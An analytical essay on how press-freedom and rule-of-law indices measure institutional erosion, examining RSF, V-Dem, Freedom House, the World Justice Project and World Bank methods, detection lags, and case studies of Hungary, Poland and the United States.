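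Counts of journalists killed depend heavily on which deaths a monitor includes. RSF says that the Israeli army has killed more than 220 journalists in Gaza since October 2023, at least 70 of them while they were working. A monitor that counts only deaths in the course of work could report about a third as many as one that counts every journalist killed.

National incident trackers, such as the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, log smaller events, including assaults at protests, seizures of cameras and court orders to reveal a source. They can publish within days and record pressure that does not lead to prison or death. Their totals also depend on how many staff look for incidents and how many journalists report them, so a rise may only mean that the tracker has become better known.

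### Fewer attacks on a silenced press

A more serious problem with all these counts is that they may not rise when repression worsens. The number of attacks is roughly the number of journalists who investigate powerful people multiplied by the chance that each is attacked. Repression raises that chance but also drives journalists out of investigative work.

Suppose 100 reporters in a country of 10 million people investigate officials, and the government jails 2 percent of them, or two reporters, each year for short terms. Its RSF abuse score is 48. The government then starts jailing 10 percent a year, but 90 of the reporters have given up or taken jobs at loyal papers, so it jails only one and the score rises to 65. Once the last ten stop, there is nobody left to jail and the score reaches 100, the same as in a country where journalists work undisturbed.

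Correcting for this would require dividing the number of attacks by the number of journalists who still do risky work, which is hard to obtain. Global totals are similarly ambiguous. RSF's *Jahresbilanz der Pressefreiheit 2025* (2025) reports 142 journalists killed in 2012 and 67 in 2025. Wars strongly affect these totals, so the fall doesn't prove that the press has become freer or that reporters have been cowed.

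RSF's redesign reduced the problem by limiting the tally to 6.7 points. In its *Classement mondial de la liberté de la presse 2025* (2025), RSF warned that physical attacks are the most visible threat to press freedom but economic pressure is more insidious.

### Hungary's purchased press

Hungary shows how the measures rate a press that a government's allies bought. Viktor Orbán and his Fidesz party governed from 2010 until they lost the election of April 2026. Rule of Law Lab's *The Repression of Independent Media in Hungary, 2010-2025* (2026) describes a campaign of legal, economic and administrative pressure, with little overt censorship.

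The Hungarian government's first step was to withdraw most advertising from independent media, which Freedom House says it did within a few years of taking office. Outlets that lost revenue became easier to buy. RSF (2024) gives the example of Index.hu, a large news site that entrepreneurs close to Fidesz took over in 2020 after its income shrank. A pro-government foundation, KESMA, came to hold about 500 national and local outlets, and RSF estimated that Fidesz controlled 80 percent of the country's media. CMPF's *Hungary 2026* (2026) reports that the Swiss publisher Ringier sold most of its Hungarian titles in 2025 to a company with ties to the government.

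Hungarian journalists rarely faced physical assault, and RSF's country page listed none killed or in detention, so counts of killed and jailed journalists did not reflect media capture there. CPJ (2026), through its deputy advocacy director for the EU, said the capture had turned much of the press into "de facto propaganda mouthpieces", but that judgment appears in a press statement and is not reflected in CPJ's prison census.

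The table compares the measures. Its last three columns are a judgment from what each monitor asks.

| Measure | Reading for Hungary | Ownership capture | Advertising pressure | Self-censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed and jailed counts | None | Does not appear | Does not appear | Does not appear, and may lower the count |
| RSF index | 74th of 180 in 2026 | Appears in the economic and political indicators | Appears in the economic indicator | Appears in part, as pressure to avoid certain topics |
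| Media Pluralism Monitor | 75% risk in 2026 | Appears directly | Appears directly | Appears mostly through its causes |
| *Freedom in the World* | 65 of 100 in 2026 | Appears within one indicator | Appears within the same indicator | Appears within the same indicator |
| V-Dem media indicators | Separate ratings by country experts | Appears indirectly, as biased coverage | Appears only through its effects | Appears directly |

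The Media Pluralism Monitor is the best suited to measuring this kind of capture. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF), at the European University Institute in Florence, runs it with EU funding. Researchers combine about 200 variables into 20 indicators in four areas, according to CMPF's *Media Pluralism Monitor*. It is an exposure index, meaning it rates how vulnerable a country is to harm more than how much harm has occurred. Hungary's overall risk was 75 percent, the average of 85 percent for market plurality, 80 for political independence, 69 for fundamental protection and 66 for social inclusiveness. The two areas with the highest risk cover concentrated ownership, state advertising and control of public broadcasting.

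The Monitor also found that independent local coverage had almost disappeared in Hungary. The Monitor's main limitation is that it rates only the 27 EU members and four candidate countries.

V-Dem's experts rate censorship, harassment and self-censorship separately, as well as how many major outlets routinely criticise the government. The separate ratings help identify a silenced press, because a fall in harassment together with a rise in self-censorship suggests that journalists have stopped publishing work that provokes attacks. However, experts can only infer self-censorship, because there is no public list of the stories that editors decided not to run.

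Hungary's media regulator, NMHH, disputes much of this. It argues that monitors don't always cite their sources or use sources with different viewpoints, and that major Hungarian outlets represent many opinions. NMHH is hardly neutral, since Fidesz nominated every member of its Media Council, according to CMPF. But it is right that some variety remained, as RSF lists a large television network, a daily, a weekly and several news sites that stayed independent. Orbán's government then lost the election by a wide margin. Media capture on this scale had weakened detection, especially outside the cities, but had not ended it.

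### Rising ranks and falling scores

The Hungarian results also show how RSF's totals and ranks can mislead:

| Indicator | 2023 score and rank | 2024 score and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 45.63 (130th) | 38.55 (124th) |
| Economic | 43.94 (112th) | 48.23 (68th) |
| Legal | 70.94 (55th) | 67.88 (67th) |
| Sociocultural | 72.62 (70th) | 74.29 (46th) |
| Safety | 81.66 (62nd) | 85.97 (58th) |
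| Overall | 62.96 (72nd) | 62.98 (67th) |

The political score fell by 7 points and the legal score by 3, but gains on the other three indicators, the largest in safety, left the total almost unchanged. Because RSF takes a plain average, as V-Dem does for the liberal component of its LDI, a country can offset the loss of an independent press by leaving its journalists physically unharmed. The gap between the safety and political scores widened from 36 to 47 points, and a growing gap of this kind is a better sign of capture than the overall score.

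Hungary's political rank improved by six places in the same year because other countries deteriorated even more. Telex's *Reporters Without Borders* (2024) reports that the political indicator fell by an average of 7.6 points worldwide. A Hungarian minister could truthfully have claimed that the country had moved up the political ranking, although conditions for journalists had worsened.

Ranks also exaggerate small differences. In RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2025* (2025), only 0.13 points separated Switzerland in ninth place from Germany in eleventh. Under RSF's formula, the killing of one journalist in Switzerland would lower its score by about 4.6 points and drop it to 19th, assuming no earlier abuses and no other changes. At the other end of the ranking, Syria climbed 36 places in 2026 after the fall of the Assad regime, but RSF still rated its situation "very serious" (InPublishing,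 2026). The five indicator scores are therefore a better starting point for following one country, and the rank is useful only for comparing it with others.

### How far the measures agree

There is less evidence on whether press-freedom ratings agree than on whether democracy indices do. According to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia, a study comparing RSF's and Freedom House's ratings between 2002 and 2014 found that they became more similar. Freedom House then had a separate press index, which it says had 23 questions on legal, political and economic conditions. The finding is only modestly reassuring, because both organisations rely on specialists who follow much the same news, so their ratings could converge without becoming more accurate. The study also predates RSF's redesign, so it can't show whether the current index agrees with others.

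Even simple counts differ. On 1 December 2025, CPJ counted 330 journalists in prison and RSF counted 503 in detention. RSF's count is probably higher partly because it also includes media workers who are not journalists.

RSF and Freedom House also recorded Hungary's most recent year differently. RSF reported that press freedom there deteriorated further in 2025, and the country fell from 68th to 74th place, according to Telex's *RSF* (2026). Freedom House's *Hungary* gives a total of 65 for the same year, unchanged from the year before. In 2025, Ringier sold its titles and a government office announced an investigation of Telex, one of the largest independent news sites.

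## How rule-of-law indices measure courts and watchdogs

To reverse a wrongful decision, a judge, auditor or ombudsman has to tell the official to stop, and the official has to obey. In the pension case, the law gave the court all the power it needed, but the ministry paid only the plaintiffs.

A rule-of-law index has to describe practice as well as formal rules. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the World Bank's current method, gives the example of a country whose laws guarantee equal access to justice but whose citizens report intimidation in the courts. That country would get full marks on a checklist of statutes. Surveys would pick up the intimidation, but ideology, expectations and recent events can also influence people's answers.

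### Surveys of the public and of lawyers

The World Justice Project's *Index Methodology 2025* (2025) describes the two surveys behind the Rule of Law Index. In the first, local polling companies usually interview about 1,000 members of the public in each country. They ask up to 213 questions about people's experiences, such as bribes and disputes, and 127 about their opinions. In the second, lawyers and academics answer questionnaires on civil and commercial law, constitutional and criminal law, labour law or public health. An average of 29 per country responded for the 2025 edition. Some questions describe a detailed hypothetical case so that experts in different countries judge the same facts.

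The World Justice Project excludes judges, prosecutors and other officials from its expert survey because it wants the views of people who deal with these institutions on the public's behalf. This protects the index from officials who would praise their own work, but it also leaves out the people who know best whether a minister has tried to influence a court.

Staff convert every answer to a number from 0 to 1, average the answers to each question, and rescale the results against 2015 so that editions remain comparable. They then average the questions into 44 sub-factors, the sub-factors into eight factors, and the factors into one score. Each factor counts for an eighth. The share of each factor that comes from experts, the public and outside data varies widely (figures are rounded):

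| Factor | Experts | Public | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on government powers | 67% | 31% | 2% |
| Absence of corruption | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Open government | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| Fundamental rights | 76% | 23% | 2% |
| Order and security | 11% | 34% | 54% |
| Regulatory enforcement | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Civil justice | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Criminal justice | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Whole index | 65% | 26% | 9% |

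These shares matter because the two surveys run on different schedules. Experts answer every year between February and June, but the public poll takes place only every few years, so the public's part of the score stays the same between polls. The 2025 edition still used a poll from 2021 for the United States, 2018 for the United Kingdom and 2017 for Canada and Norway.

Suppose experts lower their answers on constraints on government by 0.25, as much as V-Dem's score for legislative constraints on the US executive fell in 2025. If the public's answers come from an old poll and so don't change, the score for constraints on government falls by about 0.17, and the overall score by only 0.02. A reader who follows only the overall score could easily miss a collapse in oversight.

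Experts who took part the year before also see their earlier answers. This reduces random swings but may discourage them from changing a rating. Freedom House's analysts similarly start from last year's score.

To separate real changes from chance, the World Justice Project pools the respondents of two successive years and draws 100 random samples from them. The spread of the resulting scores shows how much a factor's score might change simply because different people answered. The organisation marks a change as significant at the 10 percent level. With eight factors in 143 countries, there are 1,144 tests, so about 114 factors would be marked by chance even if nothing had changed anywhere. A single marked factor in one country is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

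Kovacic and Caperna (2022) audited the index for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and judged it reliable and statistically coherent. Coherence means, roughly, that the parts of each factor are correlated across countries, which doesn't show that the index detects a decline within one country.

### The 2026 results

The latest edition of the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index appeared on 21 October 2026. Scores fell in 62 percent of countries and rose in 38 percent, according to the project's *Global Press Release 2026* (2026), and declines outnumbered improvements for the ninth year in a row. Radio Nacional's *Shteti i së drejtës, Shqipëria humbet 4 vende në renditjen botërore* (2026) reports that scores ranged from 0.26 for Venezuela to 0.90 for Denmark. The edition drew on 3,400 expert surveys, as Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Ranks 142nd in 2026 Rule of Law Index* (2026)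 reports, compared with more than 4,100 a year earlier. With about 24 experts per country, the averages are a little less precise than the year before.

The 62 percent includes declines too small to mean much. Curierul Național's *România se clasează pe locul 45 din 143* (2026) reports that scores fell in 17 of the 31 countries in the European Union, European Free Trade Association and North America group. But Canada, the United Kingdom and most EU members showed no significant change.

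Judicial limits on government weakened in 63 percent of countries and civil justice in 64 percent, and improper government influence was a central cause. But civil courts became more accessible and affordable in 54 percent. In many countries, people like the pensioners may now find it easier to sue a ministry but face a court that is more exposed to that ministry's pressure.

The United States dropped three places to 30th, according to La Opinión's *Índice mundial alerta sobre retroceso del Estado de derecho* (2026). Its score fell by 1.8 percent, or about 0.012, to 0.67. The country lost ten places in civil justice and seven in fundamental rights. Civil justice may have moved so much partly because its score comes almost entirely from experts, so old poll answers do little to keep it stable.

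This decline followed one in the 2025 edition that was larger relative to other countries' declines. The United States had the sixth-largest fall in the world that year, and seven of its eight factors worsened, according to Business Law Today's *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds*. The article attributes the fall to weaker rights, weaker constraints on government and a perception that officials escape punishment for misconduct. Still, the fall was at most 3.9 percent, because the World Justice Project (2025) gave that figure for Mozambique, which had the third-largest fall. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index for the United States fell by 24 percent in the same year.

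Poland's score on the World Justice Project (WJP) Rule of Law Index rose 4.22 percent between 2023 and 2026, the largest gain of any country. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska liderem odnowy. Wskaźnik Praworządności WJP 2026* (2026) reports that the WJP credits a revival of democratic checks and institutional safeguards. A new government took office in December 2023, but President Andrzej Duda held up its central bill on judicial appointments the following year, so practice may have improved before the law changed.

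Part of Poland's gain may reflect a change in who was polled rather than a real improvement. The World Justice Project lists a 2018 poll of the country's three big cities and a much larger national poll from 2024, which was too late to be used in the 2023 edition.

### The World Bank's weighted average

The World Bank's Rule of Law indicator combines other organisations' ratings of courts, police, contract enforcement, property rights and the likelihood of crime and violence. The Bank's six governance indicators together use 35 sources, few of which cover every country.

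The Bank combines them with an unobserved components model, which treats each rating as a noisy reading of the same hidden quantity. In its traditional form, the rating that source k gives a country is:

yₖ = aₖ + bₖ(g + eₖ)

- g is the country's true rule of law, in units where the standard deviation across countries is 1 and the average is 0.
- aₖ and bₖ convert this quantity to the source's own scale.
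- eₖ is the source's error, with a variance of vₖ.

The model estimates vₖ from how closely each source agrees with the others. A source that usually agrees gets a small variance and therefore a large weight:

weight of source k = (1/vₖ) / (1 + Σ 1/vⱼ)

standard error = 1 / √(1 + Σ 1/vⱼ)

The sum runs over every source that rates the country. If there are two sources, with error variances of 0.25 and 1, their weights are 4/6 and 1/6, and the remaining 1/6 goes to the world average. The standard error of the estimate is 0.41. A third source with an error variance of 0.25 would reduce it to 0.32.

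Publishing a standard error is a strength because it helps readers avoid treating small gaps between countries as differences in their courts. But the formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent. Analysts at several organisations may make the same mistake because they read the same article about a court ruling or looked at one another's ratings. In the model, their agreement then counts as evidence that they are right.

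Suppose a model combines nine sources, and each source's error has two parts, one unique to that source and one shared by all nine, each with a variance of 0.25. The model detects only the separate errors and reports a standard error of 1/√(1 + 9 × 4), or 0.16. The actual error is about 0.5, three times as large, because averaging does not reduce the shared part. Adding more sources would lower the reported standard error but leave the actual error at about 0.5.

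Weighting sources by agreement can also penalize the most useful one. If a household survey records a change that analysts abroad have missed, its results will differ from theirs, and over time the model will give the survey less weight.

In December 2025 the World Bank revised the method. The earlier version held the world average constant, so an equal decline in the rule of law everywhere would have changed no country's score. The world average can now vary from year to year, and a new scale from 0 to 100 uses fixed benchmark countries, according to Jiang and colleagues. The Bank recalculated all scores back to 1996, but the revised series ends in 2024, so it does not cover the American decline of 2025. *Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) also cautions that the indicators are often too coarse to guide specific reforms.

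### Independence, compliance and the European Commission's reports

V-Dem's experts rate court independence and government compliance separately. They judge how often the highest court merely follows the government's wishes in cases that matter to the government, and how often the government carries out important rulings it disagrees with. They also answer questions about purges of judges and court packing, which means adding judges for political reasons.

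Separate ratings for compliance and independence show what kind of failure has occurred. Compliance falls first when a government defies an independent court. If the government fills the court with allies instead, independence falls, but compliance may look excellent because the court no longer rules against the government on anything important. A high compliance score is therefore reassuring only if the independence score is also high.

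Since 2020, the European Commission has published a yearly report on the rule of law in every EU member state, covering the justice system, corruption, the media and other checks on government. The reports contain recommendations but no overall score. Their advantage is detail, which can include the post that is vacant, the law that allowed the vacancy and the ruling that a ministry ignored. But to tell whether a country is getting worse, readers have to compare several years of cautiously worded reports.

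The Commission also publishes the EU Justice Scoreboard, which has compared national justice systems since 2013, including how long cases take and how much governments spend on courts. *How to Develop the EU Justice Scoreboard* proposes turning it into an index by combining expert opinions into a single number, which would make it more useful in disputes with governments that undermine their courts. A single number would attract more attention, but if it replaced the separate figures, readers couldn't tell a backlog from a captured court. The LDI has a similar problem because it combines different failures.

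### A vacant post under an unchanged law

Suppose a new government in the pensioners' country changes no statutes. Under the law, the ombudsman may still demand any file, and court rulings still bind every ministry. But when the ombudsman's term ends, parliament leaves the post vacant, and the budget cuts the office's investigators from 40 to 12. The minister's allies fill three vacancies on the highest court. The next time a lower court orders back payments, the ministry ignores the ruling.

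An index based only on written law would not change. The table gives a judgment, based on the questions each publisher asks, about where these changes would appear in other indices.

| Change in practice | V-Dem | World Justice Project | World Bank | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant ombudsman's post | Oversight by bodies other than the legislature | Independent auditing and review | Voice and Accountability, not Rule of Law | The report can describe it |
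| Fewer investigators | The same question, if experts notice | The same sub-factor, if experts notice | Probably nowhere | The report can describe it |
| Allies on the highest court | Judicial independence, perhaps court packing | Judicial limits on government | Rule of Law, if its sources change | The report can describe it |
| Ignored ruling | Compliance with courts | Judicial limits on government, enforcement of civil judgments | Rule of Law, if its sources change | The report can describe it |

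V-Dem's separate ratings would give the clearest numerical signal, but they could mislead a hasty reader. V-Dem's index of legislative constraints includes oversight by other bodies, so losing the ombudsman would lower it even if parliament's own committees worked as before.

A sharp decline in independent auditing would barely change a country's overall score in the Rule of Law Index. Independent auditing and review is one of six sub-factors under constraints on government, which is one of eight factors, so it makes up a forty-eighth of the overall score. If its score dropped from 0.70 to 0.40, the factor score would fall by 0.05 and the overall score by about 0.006. The publisher rounds scores to two decimal places, so the published overall score might not change.

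The staff cut is the hardest change to detect. An office with twelve investigators can still publish reports, and a lawyer who doesn't work with it may take years to notice that it opens fewer cases. The budget and the staff list would show the cut immediately, but none of the three numerical indices uses them to detect staff cuts.

### Watchdogs without a question of their own

Every major index has several questions about courts, but most of the agencies that find errors inside government share one question or have none. V-Dem's question about oversight covers audit chiefs, prosecutors and ombudsmen together, so an expert who thinks the audit office is excellent and the ombudsman useless has to give one rating for both. The steep fall in this score for the United States shows that experts saw serious damage, but not how much of it was to inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct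 within federal agencies, and how much was to prosecutors.

The World Bank puts oversight bodies under its Voice and Accountability indicator, along with elections, access to information and the media, so someone who consulted only its Rule of Law indicator would miss them.

Both publishers devote a heading to regulation, but the Bank's Regulatory Quality indicator concerns policies that promote private business, according to Jiang and colleagues. It is not designed to score a country higher when a regulator orders a company to withdraw a harmful product, although that is the kind of correction that matters here. The Rule of Law Index rates whether officials enforce regulations in practice. Its experts' fields include labour law and public health, so it probably covers workplace inspectors better than the authorities that supervise banks or personal data.

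Public-records offices fall within the index's open government factor, where the United States ranked 20th in 2026, its best result on any factor. Public polling makes up 30 percent of the factor's score, and the most recent American poll listed in the 2025 methodology dates from 2021. Unless Americans have been polled since, part of the rank is based on answers they gave under an earlier administration.

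The Rule of Law Index has no factor or sub-factor for statistical agencies, and V-Dem's oversight question does not mention them. These agencies cannot stop an official, but auditors and reporters depend on their figures. If a statistics office stopped publishing the number of pensions paid in each district, a sudden drop of several thousand would be much harder to spot.

### Agreement between countries and over time

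R-bloggers' *Close Enough?* (2026) tested whether the World Bank's Rule of Law indicator could substitute for the Rule of Law Index. The two measures broadly agreed in comparisons between countries. Results for a single country need care, according to the post, because real institutional change is harder to tell from measurement noise.

Some of the agreement among the indices comes from how they are made, since the World Bank's sources overlap with the other indices and the World Justice Project checks its scores against those of V-Dem and Freedom House.

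Indices that rank countries alike, as V-Dem and Freedom House do, can still show different yearly changes, because their errors can be small compared with the differences between countries but large compared with the changes from one year to the next. Suppose two indices have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, and true scores differ between countries with a standard deviation of 0.15. The correlation between the indices will be about 0.98. If true scores change from one year to the next with a standard deviation of 0.01, and errors are also independent from year to year, the correlation between the yearly changes will be only about 0.11.

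The measures all point to a decline in the rule of law in the United States. Scores fell in both V-Dem's data and the Rule of Law Index. Bright Line Watch's *Erosion of the rule of law in Trump’s second term* (2026) surveyed federal judges, lawyers and law professors in February and March 2026, who reported significant erosion, including politicised law enforcement. The survey is a useful check because it includes sitting judges, whom the Rule of Law Index leaves out. The measures disagree much more about the size of the decline, so anyone who waited for all of them to show a large fall would have missed it.

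## How long erosion takes to appear in a published score

Even when the indices agree that a country has declined, they report the decline after the fact. The detection lag between an act of erosion and the first score that shows it consists of several delays. Some are set by the calendar, while others depend on the kind of act and which questions it affects, and can add years.

### The wait set by the calendar

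For a question that experts answer afresh every year, the lag is a simple sum:

lag = time until effects are visible + wait for the reference date + wait for publication

V-Dem's scores for 2025 describe the situation on 31 December 2025, their reference date, and V-Dem published them in March 2026. If a government dismissed a watchdog in mid-January 2025, the effect was visible at once, but the reference date was eleven and a half months away and publication took another two and a half, so the lag was about 14 months. For a dismissal in December, the lag was under three months. If acts of erosion occur evenly through the year, the average lag is about eight and a half months.

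The same arithmetic, applied to each publisher's recent schedule, gives these waits for acts with immediate effects:

| Index | Period described | Published | Shortest wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | 31 December | March | Under 3 months | About 14 months |
| *Freedom in the World* | January to December | March | Under 3 months | About 14 months |
| RSF index | January to December | Around 3 May | 4 to 5 months | About 16 months |
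| Rule of Law Index, expert answers | February to June | October | About 4 months | About 15 months |
| World Bank indicators | 2024 | December 2025 | About 12 months | About 23 months |

An act takes longest to appear in the Rule of Law Index if it happens in July, just after the experts have sent in their answers. The delays given for the World Bank's scores are minimums, because some of the ratings the Bank combines may describe an earlier period.

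Freedom House and RSF used to publish earlier in the year. The Ukrainian human rights group KHPG reported the findings of the 2012 edition of *Freedom in the World* on 20 January 2012 (KHPG, *Freedom House*, 2012), and RSF published its index five days later. Freedom House now publishes about two months later in the year than it did then, and RSF more than three months later. V-Dem now publishes earlier than it used to. Its main 2017 release came out in May, and every new version since 2020 has come out in March (V-Dem, 2026).

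### Acts whose effects come later

Some laws do no visible damage for months or years. Hungary's media law took effect in January 2011, but Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, did not have to stop broadcasting in four counties until October, after the new regulator kept it from renewing its licence for five frequencies. Parliament passed a new electoral law in December 2011, and Hungarians first voted under it in the 2014 general election, more than two years later. An expert who rates only how elections work in practice would have had no election under the new law to rate until then.

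Raters can avoid this wait by judging a law's text. Freedom House (2012) did so in *Nations in Transit*, its survey of post-communist countries, which rates each area from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). In the edition covering 2011, it worsened Hungary's electoral process rating from 1.75 to 2.25, citing gerrymandered districts and other provisions of a law under which no election had yet been held.

The disadvantage is that raters then count harms that may never occur. In late 2010 Hungary's parliament required journalists to reveal their sources for articles on national security or public safety. In December 2011 the Constitutional Court struck down a provision on revealing confidential sources, according to CPJ's *Attacks on the Press in 2011* (2012). A low rating for that provision would have measured a real threat, but the country's institutions corrected it within about a year.

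### Election questions and old polls

V-Dem asks its experts about features of a particular election, such as fraud, only in election years, and carries those ratings forward until the next election. The 2025 United States scores on these questions are therefore based on the 2024 election. V-Dem says the questions count heavily in its Electoral Democracy Index, which limits how far the country's score on the index could fall in 2025.

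Suppose that experts would have lowered the score for clean elections from 0.90 to 0.70 if V-Dem had asked them. Under the EDI's formula, the index would then have been about 0.65 instead of 0.74, and the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) about 0.50 instead of 0.57. The published data do not indicate that such a fall took place, but they could not have shown it if it had. Nord and colleagues report that the electoral components "remain stable – for now", but this stability is partly a result of when V-Dem asks experts about elections.

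The next federal elections are in November 2026. If V-Dem keeps to its timetable, new ratings will describe conditions on 31 December 2026 and appear in March 2027. A change in January 2025 that affected only the election questions would therefore take 26 months to appear in the scores. Two years of change would also appear at once, so a reader could mistake gradual damage for a sudden collapse. In countries that vote every four or five years, the delay can be twice as long.

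Opinion polls can be older still. The 2025 edition of the Rule of Law Index used a US poll from 2021, so nearly a third of the country's score for constraints on government described conditions four years earlier. Experts' answers for the same factor were only a few months old. The published score therefore mixes data from different dates, and the public's share stays out of date until the next poll, whenever that takes place.

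### Why today's data cannot show what readers knew

V-Dem recalculates its scores for all countries and years with each release, replacing the previous vintage (the dataset as it stood when first published). The year a declining country's score begins to fall in the current download therefore does not show whether the index gave early warning.

V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) explains why the scores change. Experts may revise their ratings for earlier years if they come across better information, and some experts leave while others join. The measurement model also estimates a question's scores from the ratings of all countries and years together, so new ratings can change scores that no expert has reconsidered.

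Suppose that in early 2012 five experts rated how well a country's legislature had investigated the government in 2011. They gave it a 3, the same as the year before, because its committees still met and summoned ministers. Four years later, three of the experts learn that the committee chairs had suppressed every report, and they lower their ratings for 2011 to 1. The new V-Dem file therefore shows a steep fall in 2011. A researcher who used that file to test whether V-Dem gives early warning would conclude that the fall was visible in early 2012, although the scores available then showed no change.

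Revising past scores makes the historical record more accurate, as later discoveries did for CPJ's count of jailed journalists. A revision can also remove a decline that alarmed people at the time, for example if experts had overreacted to recent events. In either case, the current file shows what experts now believe about a past year.

Technical errors cause revisions too. V-Dem's version 11, released in March 2021, used the wrong method to convert dated ratings into yearly ones. This affected every value of the horizontal, vertical and diagonal accountability indices, which V-Dem recalculated for version 11.1 the same month. The original version 11 is therefore unsuitable for tracking correction capacity through those three indices.

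V-Dem warns against comparing index values from different versions. The fall in the American LDI score between 2024 and 2025 avoids this problem because both scores come from version 16. Subtracting the version 16 score for 2025 from the version 15 score for 2024 would mix real change with revisions to the scores. To test whether the index gives early warning, however, researchers have to examine each version separately and determine what a reader could have concluded from it alone.

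### Hungary after 2010

Hungary is a good case for such a test because its government changed the law quickly and on known dates. In April 2010 Fidesz and its junior partner won 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. In October the Constitutional Court rejected a retroactive 98 percent tax on large severance payments in the public sector. In November parliament amended the constitution to limit the court's jurisdiction over budget and tax matters, then passed the tax again.

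This was a direct loss of correction capacity. The equivalent in the pension case would be parliament responding to a ruling for the pensioners by taking away the court's power to hear them. Freedom House described the episode in the 2011 edition of *Freedom in the World*, along with the new media council that the ruling party dominated. Yet it left both of Hungary's ratings at 1, the best on a scale of 1 to 7, and only added a downward arrow to signal the trend. Readers of the country report could therefore learn of the damage one edition before it appeared in the ratings.

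The table gives the first clear decline in each measure, using the editions published at the time. A decline counts as clear if the number, rank or label worsened and the publisher blamed actions taken under the new government.

| Measure | First clear decline | Published | Main changes behind it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freedom in the World* | Civil liberties rating from 1 to 2 | January 2012 | Constitution (April 2011); judicial package (November 2011) | 9 months; 2 months |
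| RSF index | From 23rd to 40th place | 25 January 2012 | Media law (in force January 2011); constitutional reform (December 2011) | Almost 13 months; about 1 month |
| *Freedom of the Press*, Freedom House | From Free to Partly Free | Early May 2012 | Loss of Klubrádió's frequencies (October 2011), among other causes | About 7 months |
| Judicial rating in *Nations in Transit* | From 2.25 to 2.75 | 2012 | Overhaul of court administration (November 2011) | At most 13 months |
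| V-Dem | None published at the time | First public data in January 2016 | All of the above | At least 4 to 5 years |

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2012* (2012) attributes the change in civil liberties to constitutional and legal changes that threatened judicial independence. The judicial package gave wide powers over appointments to the head of a new office, whom parliament elected for nine years. The new constitution also sent at least 274 judges into early retirement. The package took only two months to affect the published score, because parliament passed it just before the end of the rating year and Freedom House rated the threat before the package took effect in January 2012.

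The V-Dem row is incomplete because it lacks scores from an early version of the dataset. V-Dem did not release data to the public until 2016, so no reader could have used it as a warning in 2011 or 2012. *V-Dem Dataset V6.2* has complete data for 173 countries up to 2012, but covers only 113 of them for 2013 and 2014 and only 76 for 2015, according to its catalogue entry (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2017). This comparison does not include Hungary's scores from the oldest versions, which are held in outside archives and would show whether the first public file already contained a clear decline.

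The comparison also lacks the early editions of the World Justice Project's and the World Bank's indices. The judicial rating in *Nations in Transit* is a weak substitute for them, because it comes from the same organisation as two other rows. The World Bank's current series would not replace its early editions, because the Bank has since recalculated the scores for those years.

All the dated declines in the table appeared in 2012. By then Hungary's new constitution and judicial package were in force, which made both harder to reverse. The *Nations in Transit* ratings may have been an earlier warning. Between the 2009 and 2011 editions, Hungary's rating worsened from 2.50 to 3.25 for independent media and from 2.50 to 3.00 for national governance, though part of that worsening may have occurred before the change of government. According to KHPG's summary, Hungary was also the only country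 to decline on civil society in the 2011 edition, which covered 2010.

The early signals were hard to distinguish from earlier trouble. Hungary had fallen from 10th in RSF's index in 2006 to 25th in 2009, according to XpatLoop's *Hungary Press Freedom Ranks 65th Out Of 180* (2015). Its electoral rating in *Nations in Transit* had worsened from 1.25 to 1.75 in 2007. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2007* had given the country a downward arrow after major riots, but three years later both ratings were still 1, so a reader who remembered that arrow had some reason to discount the downward arrow in 2011.

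RSF named Hungary's media law as a cause for concern within about a year of its taking effect, but its ranking gave more prominence to temporary arrests in the United States than to a lasting change in who controlled Hungary's media. Hungary fell 17 places in RSF's *Classement mondial de la liberté de la presse 2011-2012* (2012), and at least ten countries fell further. The United States dropped 27 places, to 47th, because police had arrested journalists at the Occupy Wall Street protests. iMediaEthics' *NYT Criticizes Reporters Without Borders Annual Press Freedom Ranking* reports that Andrew Rosenthal of *The New York Times* called that fall arbitrary and questioned why the country now ranked below Hungary.

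A coarse scale can also add to the lag. Freedom House's two general surveys covered the same Hungarian electoral law in the same year. *Nations in Transit*, which moves in quarter points, lowered Hungary by half a point. *Freedom in the World*, which at the time published its ratings in whole points, left political rights at 1 in both the 2012 and 2013 editions. A finer scale would have let the analysts record a concern that did not justify a full point, even with no more information than they had.

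Secondary accounts are a poor substitute for the original editions. XpatLoop ranks Hungary 56th in both 2012 and 2013, but RSF's own January 2012 list ranks it 40th. Someone who dated the decline from XpatLoop's later article would have overstated the strength of the first warning.

### Falling scores and changed labels

News reports often focus on a country's label, such as Free or Partly Free. Publishers assign these labels by cut-off scores, so a country that starts with a high score can lose many points before its label changes. *Freedom in the World* lowered Hungary's civil liberties rating in January 2012 but continued to classify the country as Free until 2019.

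A country's status label can reveal little about how fast its score is falling. In the 2018 edition, Freedom House cut Hungary's total from 76 to 72, noting that intimidation had made citizens more reluctant to speak out on politics, but kept the same label. A year later the total fell by only 2 more points, to 70, and Hungary became Partly Free. The change followed five consecutive years of decline, according to Budapest Business Journal's *‘Partly Free’*.

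*Nations in Transit* changed Hungary's label sooner. Hungary was a "consolidated democracy" in the 2012 edition, with a score of 2.86, and in the 2014 edition, with 2.96. It became a "semi-consolidated democracy" in June 2015, when its score reached 3.18 (Daily News Hungary). By then the score had worsened for seven years in a row (D&T, *Hungary reported to slip further down in democracy*, 2015). Freedom House (2020) later removed Hungary from its group of democracies after the largest drop in the survey's history.

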